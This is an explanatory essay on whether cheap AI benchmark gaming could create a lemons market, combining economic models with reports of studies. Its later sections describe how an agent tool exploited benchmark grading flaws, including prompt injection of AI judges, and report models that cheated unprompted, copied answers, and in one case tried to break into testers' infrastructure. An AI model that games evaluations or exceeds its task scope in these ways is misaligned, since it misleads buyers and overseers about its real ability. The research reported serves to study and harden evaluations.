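# Will cheap AI-generated benchmark gaming create a lemons market for technical claims?

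## What is a market for lemons, and how could technical claims become one?

A market for lemons is one where sellers know how good their products are and buyers do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a car with hidden defects. Buyers who cannot tell a lemon from a good car will offer the same price for either, based on the quality of the average car. That price is more than a lemon is worth, but it may be too low for a good car. If so, owners of good cars keep them, the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and buyers lower their offers again. Economists call this process adverse selection, and at its worst it leaves only lemons or no cars at all for sale.

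The question is whether the same could happen to technical claims, meaning statements about how well software, an AI system or a research result performs, when the people who hear them cannot easily check them. It arises now because AI can inflate a test score, write a product review or produce a paper at almost no cost, whether or not the product or research is any good.

Suppose a firm with 200 programmers wants to buy an AI coding assistant, and five vendors each publish a page of test scores. The firm's code is old, private and unlike the test problems, and a serious trial of all five products would take weeks of its programmers' time, so it relies on the scores. Only the vendors know which of the published tests they prepared for and how they did on tests they did not publish. If some vendors have raised their scores without improving their products, the firm cannot tell which ones.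 It will then discount every score, including the accurate ones, and the vendor with the best assistant may no longer be able to charge enough to cover the cost of building and running it.

### Benchmarks and how scores go wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For a coding assistant, it might be several hundred software bugs, with automatic tests that check whether each fix works. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems, either by benchmark score or by the votes of users who compare answers. A speaker at a developers' conference said such rankings have so much influence because people can recognise a popular leaderboard without the expertise and time needed to judge a benchmark's method (talk summarised by the organiser, AI Engineer, 2026).

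Gaming a benchmark means raising a score without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. The trade site DevX notes that scores can then reflect memorisation, even if the laboratory never intended it. In reward hacking, the model itself pursues a high score without doing the task, as when a coding model edits the tests so that they pass. Scores can therefore be inflated without any dishonesty by the vendor, though vendors have reasons to leave them uncorrected. In a blog post, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) observed that leaderboard positions were already worth real money, especially from investors. Later that year, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter (2025) added that good results raise a vendor's valuation and that academics who question those results do not lower it.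 *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) similarly describes the benchmarks that companies highlight as "flexible narrative devices" that serve market positioning more than measurement.

### Akerlof's used cars

The economist George Akerlof gave the problem its name in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). He used second-hand cars as the example because they are easy to picture, and did not claim that the model was realistic. In the model, one group owns all the cars and a second group owns none. Quality runs from 0 to 2, with every level equally common. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so a car of quality 1 is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, and buyers had enough money, every car would change hands. The average car has quality 1, so the average gain from trade would be half a unit per car.

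If buyers can't see quality, no car sells at any price. At a price p, up to 2, owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them. The quality of those cars runs from 0 to p and averages p/2, so a buyer values the average car on offer at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the best quarter of those cars, and the rest are worth about 0.56 on average to a buyer. Above a price of 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

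A lemons market fails because sellers know more than buyers about quality. Akerlof points out that if owners and buyers share the same estimate of each car, however rough, trade goes ahead. An AI vendor that doesn't know its score is inflated likewise has no private knowledge to exploit. Its customers may be disappointed, but Akerlof's mechanism depends on sellers who know enough to withdraw a good product when the price is too low.

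Whether the market shuts down completely also depends on the lowest possible quality and how much buyers will pay. Zhang, Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance*, show that if quality can fall to zero, buyers must be willing to pay more than twice the average quality to prevent collapse, so Akerlof's 1.5 is too low. If the lowest quality allowed is q, above zero, and buyers will pay r times the average, with r between 1 and 2, the market settles at an average quality of q/(2 − r). With a minimum quality of 0.2, the average in Akerlof's car market settles at 0.4. Cars up to quality 0.6 sell, while the better ones, about 78% of the stock, stay with their owners. So a lemons market that is still trading may have lost most of its good products.

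Akerlof's closest real-world example was health insurance for Americans over 65. As premiums rise, the people still willing to buy are increasingly those who expect to be ill, which pushes premiums up further. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. This gap fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because most medical insurance came through employers and older people had often stopped working.

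### The same problem with two kinds of tool

A version with only two qualities is easier to apply to software. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, uses a model of the same form. Suppose a good tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 60 to supply, while a bad tool is worth 20 and costs 10. Both are worth selling at the right price, because the good tool is worth 40 more than it costs and the bad tool is worth 10 more.

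Buyers cannot tell good tools from bad ones, but they know the share of bad tools, s. The average tool is then worth 100(1 − s) + 20s = 100 − 80s. If buyers compete with one another, the price rises to that amount. Good sellers need at least 60, and the price falls below that once s passes one half.

| Share of bad tools | Price buyers will pay | Profit on a good tool | Profit on a bad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
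| 10% | 92 | 32 | 82 |
| 30% | 76 | 16 | 66 |
| 50% | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| 60%, before good sellers leave | 52 | −8 | 42 |
| After good sellers leave | 20 | none sold | 10 |

Unlike Akerlof's cars, the bad tools keep selling, but the value of trading the good ones is lost. If all 100 tools sold, the 40 good ones would create 40 of value each and the 60 bad ones 10 each, for a total of 2,200. After the good sellers leave, the total is 600. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty in general includes the legitimate business it drives out, as well as what cheated customers lose.

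The last column of the table shows why the share of bad tools might grow. As long as good sellers remain, a bad tool earns more than a good one, which attracts more bad tools. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes the result for AI products as a "death spiral" in which more lemons lower the price, good sellers leave, and the share of lemons rises again. A test score can stop this, but only while bad tools cannot match it cheaply. The paper's model includes this weakness, since some lemons show high accuracy on external tests but do badly on data unlike the test data.

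The example assumes that buyers know the share of bad tools, but they may not. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment with 330 people, who could make decisions themselves or hand them to one of ten simulated AI systems. Participants who had no information about the individual systems used AI too little when lemons were scarce and too much when lemons were common, and they learned slowly. Prices were fixed and there were no real sellers, so the experiment cannot show a market collapsing. It suggests that buyers may overpay for some time after quality drops, losing money while good sellers have no reason to leave.

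### When buyers find out

How long buyers stay mistaken depends on the product. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that a buyer can judge before paying, such as a shirt, from experience goods, such as a restaurant meal, which a buyer can judge only by using them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality may stay unclear even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, so patients who can judge the advice seem to have less surgery.

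Darby and Karni described a somewhat different problem from Akerlof's. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that Akerlof's buyers cannot see a product's quality, while buyers of credence goods cannot judge what they need and have to rely on the seller who will supply it. Both problems can affect the same purchase. A consultant who recommends an expensive AI system and also installs it is in the same position as a mechanic who diagnoses a fault and also repairs it.

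Most technical products are a mixture of search, experience and credence goods. A buyer can check an AI model's price and speed before signing anything and will learn within days whether its code runs, but may not find out for years, if ever, whether that code contains a security hole. Apps are mainly experience goods, since a user soon notices if a photo editor crashes, but the user has to trust the app's maker about what it does with the photos. Scientific papers are credence goods for nearly all their readers, who will never rerun the experiments, and closer to experience goods for the few researchers who try to build on them.

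People send vulnerability reports to tell a program's maintainers about a security flaw, sometimes in the hope of a reward. These reports are an odd case because a maintainer can usually judge one before paying by trying to reproduce the flaw, but that can take hours of skilled work.

Lemons should sell best where buyers never discover that they bought one. A seller of bad experience goods needs a steady supply of new customers, because people who have used the goods know they are bad. Use is less likely to expose false claims about security or long-term reliability, so a seller who makes them can keep the same customers for years.

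### Two problems that look similar

Adverse selection concerns which products reach the market, whereas moral hazard arises here when a seller cuts quality after the sale. A vendor might launch a strong coding assistant, sign customers to year-long contracts, and then quietly switch them to a smaller, cheaper model. With the numbers above, a seller who took payment for a good tool and then supplied a bad one would save 50 per customer. Akerlof distinguished this problem from his own subject, adverse selection. An honest test before purchase would expose a lemon, but it would not protect the buyer if the product got worse in month three.

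The other problem is congestion, where there is too much output for buyers to search through. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models the harm from congestion in creative work as β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI output and β and η set how harmful that volume is. At high volumes, each doubling of D adds about the same amount of harm. Producers ignore the extra searching that each new item causes for everyone else, so total welfare can fall even though each producer gains.

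Congestion can stop trade in good products even when buyers can check quality. Suppose a buyer can learn exactly how good a tool is by spending 5 to inspect it, and a good tool creates 40 of value above its cost. If half the tools are bad, finding a good one takes two inspections on average and costs 10, so the search is worthwhile. If nine in ten are bad, it takes ten inspections on average and costs 50, so the buyer gives up, even though inspection would expose every bad tool. Vulnerability reports are more exposed to congestion than to adverse selection, because maintainers can recognise a bad report once they have spent time on it. A fee or a cap on submissions might help maintainers, but would do little for a firm that still could not tell what a benchmark score meant.

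### Market collapse and the loss of one signal

A market collapses when good sellers leave because buyers will pay only for average quality. In the example with two kinds of tool, the evidence of collapse would be a price that stays below 60 while sellers withdraw good tools. Low prices alone are weak evidence, because software may have become cheaper to make.

The failure of one signal, meaning anything a seller shows that buyers read as evidence of quality, is a much smaller event. If the firm with 200 programmers gives up on published scores and pays for a two-week trial on its own code, the scores have lost their value to it. It spends more to find a good assistant, but it can still find one and pay its vendor more than 60. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, make a similar distinction. They argue that dishonest sellers can unravel the market, with the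 additional harm that language becomes "cheap talk", words that take no money or effort to say and so give the listener no information.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) shows a signal failing in this way. In the experiment, each of ten real data tools for Amazon had an AI agent write its description, with instructions only to get the tool selected more often. AI buyers then read the descriptions and chose a tool for each of 360 questions. With all five seller models tested, the descriptions claimed more and more. Buyers still chose well with four of the models, but with the fifth, the sellers copied one another until the descriptions no longer told the tools apart, and buyers began to choose by position in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random.

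This was not yet a lemons market, because Tang and colleagues held prices equal and kept all ten tools on offer throughout, so no seller could leave. They also hid vendor names and usage counts, so buyers had only the descriptions to go on. Good tools remained available, and a buyer who always knew which one to pick would have got an answer to 98% of the questions. But in seven of the ten pairings of seller model and platform (a second set of tools covered Instagram), the most capable tool's share of the choices fell by at least ten percentage points between the start and the end. Real vendors with costs to cover might not accept that for long, and if the best ones began to withdraw, the loss of a signal would be turning into a market collapse.

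## What does theory predict when faking a good score costs almost nothing?

If anyone can fake a score for free, buyers can't learn anything from it. In economic theory, whether the market then collapses depends mainly on how common bad products already are and how much a good one costs to supply.

### When a signal is worth believing

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. One group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education doesn't raise productivity in this example, but y units of it cost the more productive workers y/2 and the others y. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is above 1, meeting it would cost the less productive workers more than the extra pay, so they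 get no education. If it is below 2, the more productive workers still gain by meeting it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its belief that education indicates productivity.

A signal is informative if it costs bad sellers more than they gain from sending it but costs good sellers less than they gain. Economists call this outcome separating, because the two groups send different signals, and call it pooling when both send the same one. If the signal costs both groups the same, they face the same choice and therefore pool.

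A cost difference between the two groups is necessary for education to sort workers, but it may not be enough. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would cost too little to deter the less productive workers, and three would cost too much for the more productive ones. Perfect sorting can also leave everyone worse off. If the groups are equally large and employers can't use education to tell them apart, they pay every worker 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, which leaves them with less than 1.5.

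Spence also found that a signal can persist after it stops being useful. If employers assume that anyone without the education is unproductive, productive and unproductive applicants may both get it, so employers never meet an applicant without it who would prove them wrong. The result is "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

### Putting a price on faking

In the earlier example, a good tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 60 to supply, while a bad tool is worth 20 and costs 10. This version adds a benchmark score. Earning it honestly costs the seller of a good tool another 10 per sale, and faking it costs the seller of a bad tool g per sale.

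If buyers trust the score, a tool with one sells for 100 and a tool without one sells for 20. Faking a score therefore raises the price by 80, so bad sellers won't fake it only if g is at least 80. The market then works, and good sellers make 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 on each tool while bad sellers make 10.

When the cost of faking a score, g, is below 80, some bad sellers start to fake. Each one lowers the average quality of scored tools, which lowers the price buyers will pay for them. More bad sellers fake until faking is no more profitable than selling without a score. A bad seller makes 10 by selling without a score. With a fake score, it makes the price of a scored tool minus 10 minus g. These profits are equal when the scored price is 20 + g, so at g = 65 a scored tool sells for 85.

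Suppose 60% of tools are bad. If g is less than 50, 20 + g is below the 70 that good sellers need to cover their costs. The price can't stay above 20 + g, because at 70 every bad seller would gain by faking, and the average scored tool would be worth only 52. So the good sellers quit, and the remaining bad tools sell for 20.

If only 30% of tools are bad, the price also follows 20 + g at first, but it stops falling at 76. Once g falls to 56, every bad seller is faking, and the average scored tool is worth 76. Good sellers then make 6 on each tool instead of 30, so they stay even if faking is free.

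| Cost of faking (g) | Price of a scored tool, 60% bad | Profit on a good tool, 60% bad | Price of a scored tool, 30% bad | Profit on a good tool, 30% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 65 | 85 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| 50 | 70 | 0 | 76 | 6 |
| 40 | 20 | none sold | 76 | 6 |
| 0 | 20 | none sold | 76 | 6 |

With these numbers, free gaming therefore causes a collapse only if bad tools make up more than 37.5% of the market, the share at which the average tool is worth 70. Without any score, the limit was 50%. It is lower now because good sellers pay 10 for a score that means nothing, as Spence's workers did for their education. Good sellers would all gain if they dropped the score together, but buyers would assume that a seller who dropped it alone was selling bad tools.

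The healthier market may not stay healthy, because bad tools still earn more than good ones (66 versus 6 when faking is free). If the market starts with 70 good tools and 30 bad ones, adding 12 more bad ones would bring it to its limit.

Faking also wastes money, and it wastes the most when its cost is intermediate. In the market with 30 bad tools in every 100, trade creates a total value of 2,400 when g is 80. At g = 56, the bad sellers spend 1,680 on faking, which leaves 720. At g = 0, the total is back to 2,400, but the bad sellers get 1,980 of it, up from 300. So if AI makes a laborious kind of cheating almost free, it may reduce the waste without making honest sellers better off.

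A tester can respond to cheaper faking by making the test harder, as long as that also raises the cost for bad sellers. In the example, good sellers can afford to spend up to 40 on a score, and bad sellers must face a cost of at least 80, so some level of difficulty will work if faking costs at least twice as much as earning the score honestly. At g = 50, faking costs five times as much, and making the test 1.6 times as demanding would restore full separation, costing good sellers 16 and bad sellers 80. If faking costs almost nothing, no level of difficulty will separate good sellers from bad ones.

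### When everyone games a little

The example divides sellers into honest good ones and dishonest bad ones, but in practice a vendor with an excellent product may also inflate its scores. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in both their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can improve on that action. An observer who sees a high score cannot tell which of the two produced it. As the stakes rise or gaming becomes easier, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

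Gaming misleads buyers when some vendors inflate their scores more than others. Suppose two coding assistants would fix 70% and 60% of the bugs in a benchmark if neither vendor gamed it. If both vendors add 15 points, the scores are 85 and 75, and a buyer who knows about the inflation can subtract it. If the first adds 5 and the second adds 25, the scores are 75 and 85, and the buyer picks the worse product even if they know that the average inflation is 15 points.

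A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* by Frankel and Kartik (2019), puts this into an equation:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the score that buyers see, η is the score without gaming, and γ is the seller's gaming ability. m measures how easy the score is to manipulate, and β measures how strongly the reward depends on the score. Both are the same for all sellers. If γ were also the same for all sellers, the last term would be a constant. If γ varies and is unrelated to quality, the share of the variation in scores that reflects quality is Var(η) / (Var(η) + m²β²Var(γ)). Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for ungamed scores and 5 points for the inflation from gaming. Then 80% of the variation reflects quality. If better tools triple m, the standard deviation of the inflation rises to 15 points, and the share drops to 31%.

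Even if AI makes gaming easy for every vendor, buyers probably can't fully correct for it by going back to subtracting a constant from each score. In slides on their model, Frankel and Kartik (2020) count willingness to cheat as part of gaming ability, and scrupulous vendors won't necessarily use a tool just because it makes cheating easy. Benchmark scores also have a ceiling, so if every vendor can get close to 100%, equal gaming leaves little difference between scores.

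In the model, a buyer does better by relying on the score less than the data seem to justify. In one illustration, a buyer who keeps adjusting to the latest evidence ends up changing its offer by 0.7 for each extra point of score. It would choose more accurately if it committed to 0.6, because sellers would then game less. The data would improve so much that 0.75 would look like the right weight, but the buyer would have to keep using 0.6. Frankel and Kartik point out that competing buyers can't easily keep such a commitment. A bank that ignores part of a credit score loses out to banks that use all of it, and a firm choosing software is in much the same position.

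Frankel and Kartik note that showing a score to a new audience can make it less useful to the existing one, because sellers then have more reason to inflate it. A benchmark that helped engineers choose between models may help them less once investors start to follow it.

Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that when a score determines a price, making it somewhat harder to game can increase gaming. This happens when most of the differences in scores already come from gaming, because buyers' trust in the score then rises faster than the opportunities to game it shrink. When the score determines only a rank, as with a fixed number of places, making it harder to game always reduces average gaming. A vendor that can charge more for every extra point is in the first situation, while one competing for a place in a top-ten list is closer to the second.

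### Tests that expect cheating

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how a tester should design a test if it knows sellers will cheat. One of their examples is vehicle emissions testing, where carmakers have used software that cleans up the exhaust only during the test. In the model, every seller wants its product approved, and faking costs more the further the faked result is from the truth.

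The best test sets its pass mark above the standard buyers care about. Sellers whose products meet that standard but miss the pass mark will cheat to pass, which does no harm because buyers want those products anyway. Sellers of substandard products would have to cheat more to pass, and they find that too expensive. In the model of muddled information, by contrast, cheating can only obscure quality.

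How well this works depends on the cost of faking. In one case the paper plots, quality is spread evenly from −3 to 2, buyers want everything above 0, and approval is worth 1 to the seller. Faking a result that is d above the truth costs k × d/(1 + d), where k scales the cost. If k is 2, a pass mark of 1 sorts the products perfectly, because a seller whose product is just below 0 would have to spend about 2 × 1/2 = 1 to reach the mark, as much as approval is worth.

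When k is below 1.5, some substandard products can reach even the highest possible mark, 2. The tester then has to approve some of them at random, so that their sellers have less to gain from faking. When k is below 1.25, the tester must also reject some good products. At k = 1, good products pass 80% of the time and those just below the standard pass 13% of the time. At k = 0.1, good products pass 8% of the time and those just below the standard about 1%.

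If faking is free, buyers learn nothing from any test of this kind. They can only judge by the average quality, which is −0.5 here, so they reject everything. If the average were above 0, they would accept everything. Free faking had a similar effect in the tool example, where the market survived only if the average tool was worth enough.

Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when faking costs nothing, test results are useful only if buyers can see how much a seller has cheated and mark down its results accordingly. Their slides on *Test Design under Falsification* describe a simple version, in which the tester adds a vague grade covering a mixture of good and bad products. Buyers accept that grade as long as nobody fakes. If they see a seller faking, they know the grade now contains more bad products and may stop accepting it, so the seller loses approvals it would have had honestly. In an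 earlier version of the paper, Perez and Skreta found that the best such test gives the buyer at least half the value of full information.

### Hiding the questions

AI vendors can also raise a score without faking anything, by training their models on the kinds of task in the benchmark and neglecting the rest. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by how much each one matters. The developer wants the highest published score. Each knows of only some of these tasks, and the developer may know of some that the evaluator does not. The evaluator announces its scoring rule first, and the developer then decides what to train for.

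No scoring rule can guarantee the best outcome if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves anything out, because the developer has no reason to work on a task it knows will not count. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random and keeps the list it draws from private, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks might be on the list. It may even train for tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because it can't tell which tasks those are.

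The benefit depends on what the developer believes about the test. The paper shows that the loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between those beliefs and the tasks' true importance, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. A developer that correctly guesses the test is narrow will train narrowly.

Random task selection also gives less protection over time. A score based on a single task is too noisy for a leaderboard, so the evaluator has to use several, say k per round. This divides the variance of the score by roughly k, but it also reveals k more tasks to the developer each round. After t rounds, the limit on the loss is 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks, the limit after 50 rounds is half of its maximum if 8 tasks are revealed per round, and 11% of its maximum if one is.

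The evaluator can recover if it keeps finding what its test misses and adding it. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of the game, using a pool of 400 tasks built from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and an evaluator that initially knew about four of eight underlying skills. The loss kept growing without updates, but with them it rose at first and then fell, and faster updates led to a smaller final loss. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which is what many benchmarks do by default, according to the paper. But updating is slow. HELM, a well-known set of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

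The model has one developer and no buyers or prices, so it cannot show a market collapsing. It also assumes that the developer really improves at whatever the test measures. In the tool example, private and changing questions raise g, because a vendor that doesn't know what will be on the test has fewer ways to score well with a bad product.

### What silence tells a buyer

Besides deciding whether to fake a result, a seller can decide whether to publish one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that a seller with a poor product cannot gain by keeping quiet. His example is a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may label a box "at least six apples" or leave it blank, but may not lie. A sensible buyer will conclude that a box labelled "at least six"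 holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer will conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. The economist Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion, also in 1981.

Suppose that each of the five vendors of coding assistants has taken the same reliable test and that buyers know this. The vendor with the best result publishes it. Buyers then lower their opinion of the other four, so the second-best vendor gains by publishing too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. No law has to require publication. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never buy from it again.

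All of this assumes that claims are true and that anyone can check them at no cost after the sale. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a buyer can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Many technical claims are more like the doctor's. If a seller can put a convincing "at least 100 apples" label on an empty box for nothing, buyers learn nothing from the label. A law against false claims would help only if someone could detect them.

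The argument also fails if sellers can choose which test to report, even when every published number is correct. Grossman's buyers know the seller has counted the apples, but buyers of AI products often don't know which tests a vendor has run. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) models this kind of uncertainty with a seller that has private access to a test of some accuracy and can always use a less accurate one. A buyer who sees only a weak test can't tell whether the vendor had a better one and avoided it.

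Publishing only the best result can raise a vendor's reported score substantially. For example, a vendor's model might average 60% across many similar benchmarks, with random variation of about 5 points (one standard deviation). If the vendor runs five benchmarks and publishes the best score, it can expect to report about 66%. If it runs 20, it can expect about 69%. Buyers could correct for this if they knew how many benchmarks each vendor ran. If they don't know, and vendors run different numbers, the scores are muddled in the way Frankel and Kartik describe.

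Buyers may be misled even if a vendor publishes all its results. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender who can secretly replace one test with another, as long as the overall mix of results stays the same. For example, a software company might promise a gold rating to the best fifth of its products. Customers can count the gold ratings, but they can't check whether they went to the best products or the ones the company most wanted to sell. In this model, one possible outcome is always that the ratings mean nothing and buyers ignore them, since the sender then gains nothing by switching tests.

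### Conditions for a collapse

Taken together, these models suggest that cheap gaming will cause a market to collapse only under fairly demanding conditions:

- Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, or can do so only at a cost that uses up most of what they would gain.
- They are slow to find out afterwards which sellers let them down, although they have learned enough about the market as a whole to lower what they will pay.
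- Bad sellers are numerous. In the tool example, they must make up more than 37.5% of the market when a score costs little to fake.
- Good quality is expensive to supply. If a good tool cost 40 instead of 60, its seller would stay in the market with 60% bad tools even when faking was free. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, make a related point about freelance programmers: if the ablest were also the cheapest, employers could hire on price alone and would not need a signal.
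- Good sellers have no other credible way to stand out. In the example, they would pay up to 40 per sale for a different signal, such as a free trial or a guarantee, if it would cost bad sellers at least 80 to copy.

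## How cheap has it become to game an AI benchmark?

In the tool example, how well the market worked depended on g, the cost to a bad seller of faking a score. For many AI benchmarks, that cost now looks low. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding assistant look for flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and it reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Benchmarks that keep the model well apart from the grading program are much harder to game, at least after some repairs.

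All ten benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Because an agent can do more than pick an answer, it has more ways to get a score it hasn't earned.

### Gaming by sellers and cheating by models

A vendor can game a benchmark on purpose, but reward hacking can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Most of the studies below call reward hacking "cheating". Developers train models by rewarding them for success on tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers have to design those tasks carefully, or the model may settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

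METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, described early examples of models from several developers exploiting bugs in its scoring code in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The models seemed to have understood the task, because they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a published score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bugs in open-source software. According to Wang and colleagues, who cite an issue on the model's GitHub page, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the software's version history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%. The model could probably have fixed some of those bugs by itself, so its score without copying may lie between the two figures.

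A buyer who saw only the 81.4% could not have known whether the company had planned this. A vendor that taught its model to look up the fixes would publish the same number as one that never read the records of its test runs. Customers usually can't read those records. The second vendor can but may prefer not to, and until it does, it has no private knowledge to exploit.

### An automatic search for flaws

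In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an AI agent could score highly on benchmarks without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last. A month later, Wang and colleagues, also at Berkeley, published BenchJack, a tool that automates the search for ways to game benchmarks.

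BenchJack directs a commercial coding assistant, Claude Code, through three stages. It first maps how a benchmark runs its tasks and grades the results. Next it checks the code against a list of known types of flaws. Finally it writes a program that tries to score as high as possible without doing the tasks, runs it, and improves it. The program has to start the benchmark in the official way, may not alter it beforehand, and may use only the information and actions a model would have during the test. In principle, a model could therefore get the same score in an ordinary run.

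The ten benchmarks cover software engineering, machine learning, web browsing, desktop computing and network management, and each is either regularly used by leading AI companies or among the newest coding tests. AgentBench was the only one without a near-perfect score. One exploit worked on a third of its tasks, which are too varied for any single trick to work on all of them.

BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes:

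- The model and the grading program share an environment, so the model can interfere with the grading.
- The correct answers are somewhere the model can reach.
- The grading program executes material that the model has submitted.
- An AI judge reads the model's answer alongside its own instructions, and may follow instructions hidden in the answer.
- The grading program accepts any answer that happens to contain the right words.
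- The scoring rules skip a check or award a pass by default.
- The grading program accepts test results that the model could have written itself.
- The model has permissions that the task doesn't require, such as unrestricted internet access.

Most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. One flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score, so a benchmark with 30 small flaws may be safer than one with a single large flaw.

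Wang and colleagues don't report how much money or time an audit takes, only that BenchJack "can be costly" on bigger benchmarks or with more expensive agents. The human effort seems small, though. A user can start a condensed version of the tool from a coding assistant with one command, and the exploit that defeats SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted version of SWE-bench, is nine lines long.

The exact cost of finding an exploit may not matter much to a vendor, who has to find it only once. In the tool example, g was a cost per sale. If the search cost $10,000 and the vendor sold 1,000 subscriptions, g would be $10, and it would keep falling as sales grew.

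BenchJack is better evidence of what a vendor could do than of what models do. It reads the benchmark's source code before it starts. A vendor can likewise study a public benchmark's code for as long as it likes, but a model under test may be unable to read the code first. Wang and colleagues did not show that leading models use these exploits in normal runs, and they say that some might be hard for a model to create.

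A perfect score would invite questions, and anyone who read the submitted work could see the exploit. A vendor trying to avoid detection would probably use it on only a few tasks, to gain a few points. Cheating this way should be easiest when the vendor runs the test itself and publishes only the result.

### How often models cheat unasked

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Each task has a defined scope and rules. AISI counts any action outside them as cheating, and nobody prompted the models to cheat.

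Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested attempted to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs depending on the model. AISI used an AI monitor to find these attempts and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI takes this as a sign that training methods have a large influence.

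The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not part of the task, and probed the testing software for answers. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model attempting it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Asking the models about their conduct did not help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

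*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, found higher rates. It tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench. The puzzles come from past competitions, so solutions are often available online, and the models had web search. With no instruction about cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33% of tasks. Of their 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. Only one model never cheated, and it didn't pass any tasks.

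In this study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 19 of the 23 tasks, so a buyer who compared only the raw scores would have rated them equal. Without cheating, GPT-5.5 passed 15, Opus 4.7 passed 11 and Opus 4.8 passed 8.

But counting only clean passes can understate what models are able to do. When Kouremetis and colleagues added a short instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks, all without cheating. It had apparently been able to solve most of them and had taken a shortcut anyway. Across all the models, the average pass rate without an instruction was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only clean passes. The clean pass rate rose to 36.0% with the short instruction and 34.4% with a longer, sterner one. This suggests that cheating had inflated the average score by perhaps 5 to 7 percentage points, rather than the 15-point gap between all passes and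 clean passes without an instruction. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and chance alone could change a model's total by about four tasks, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one model.

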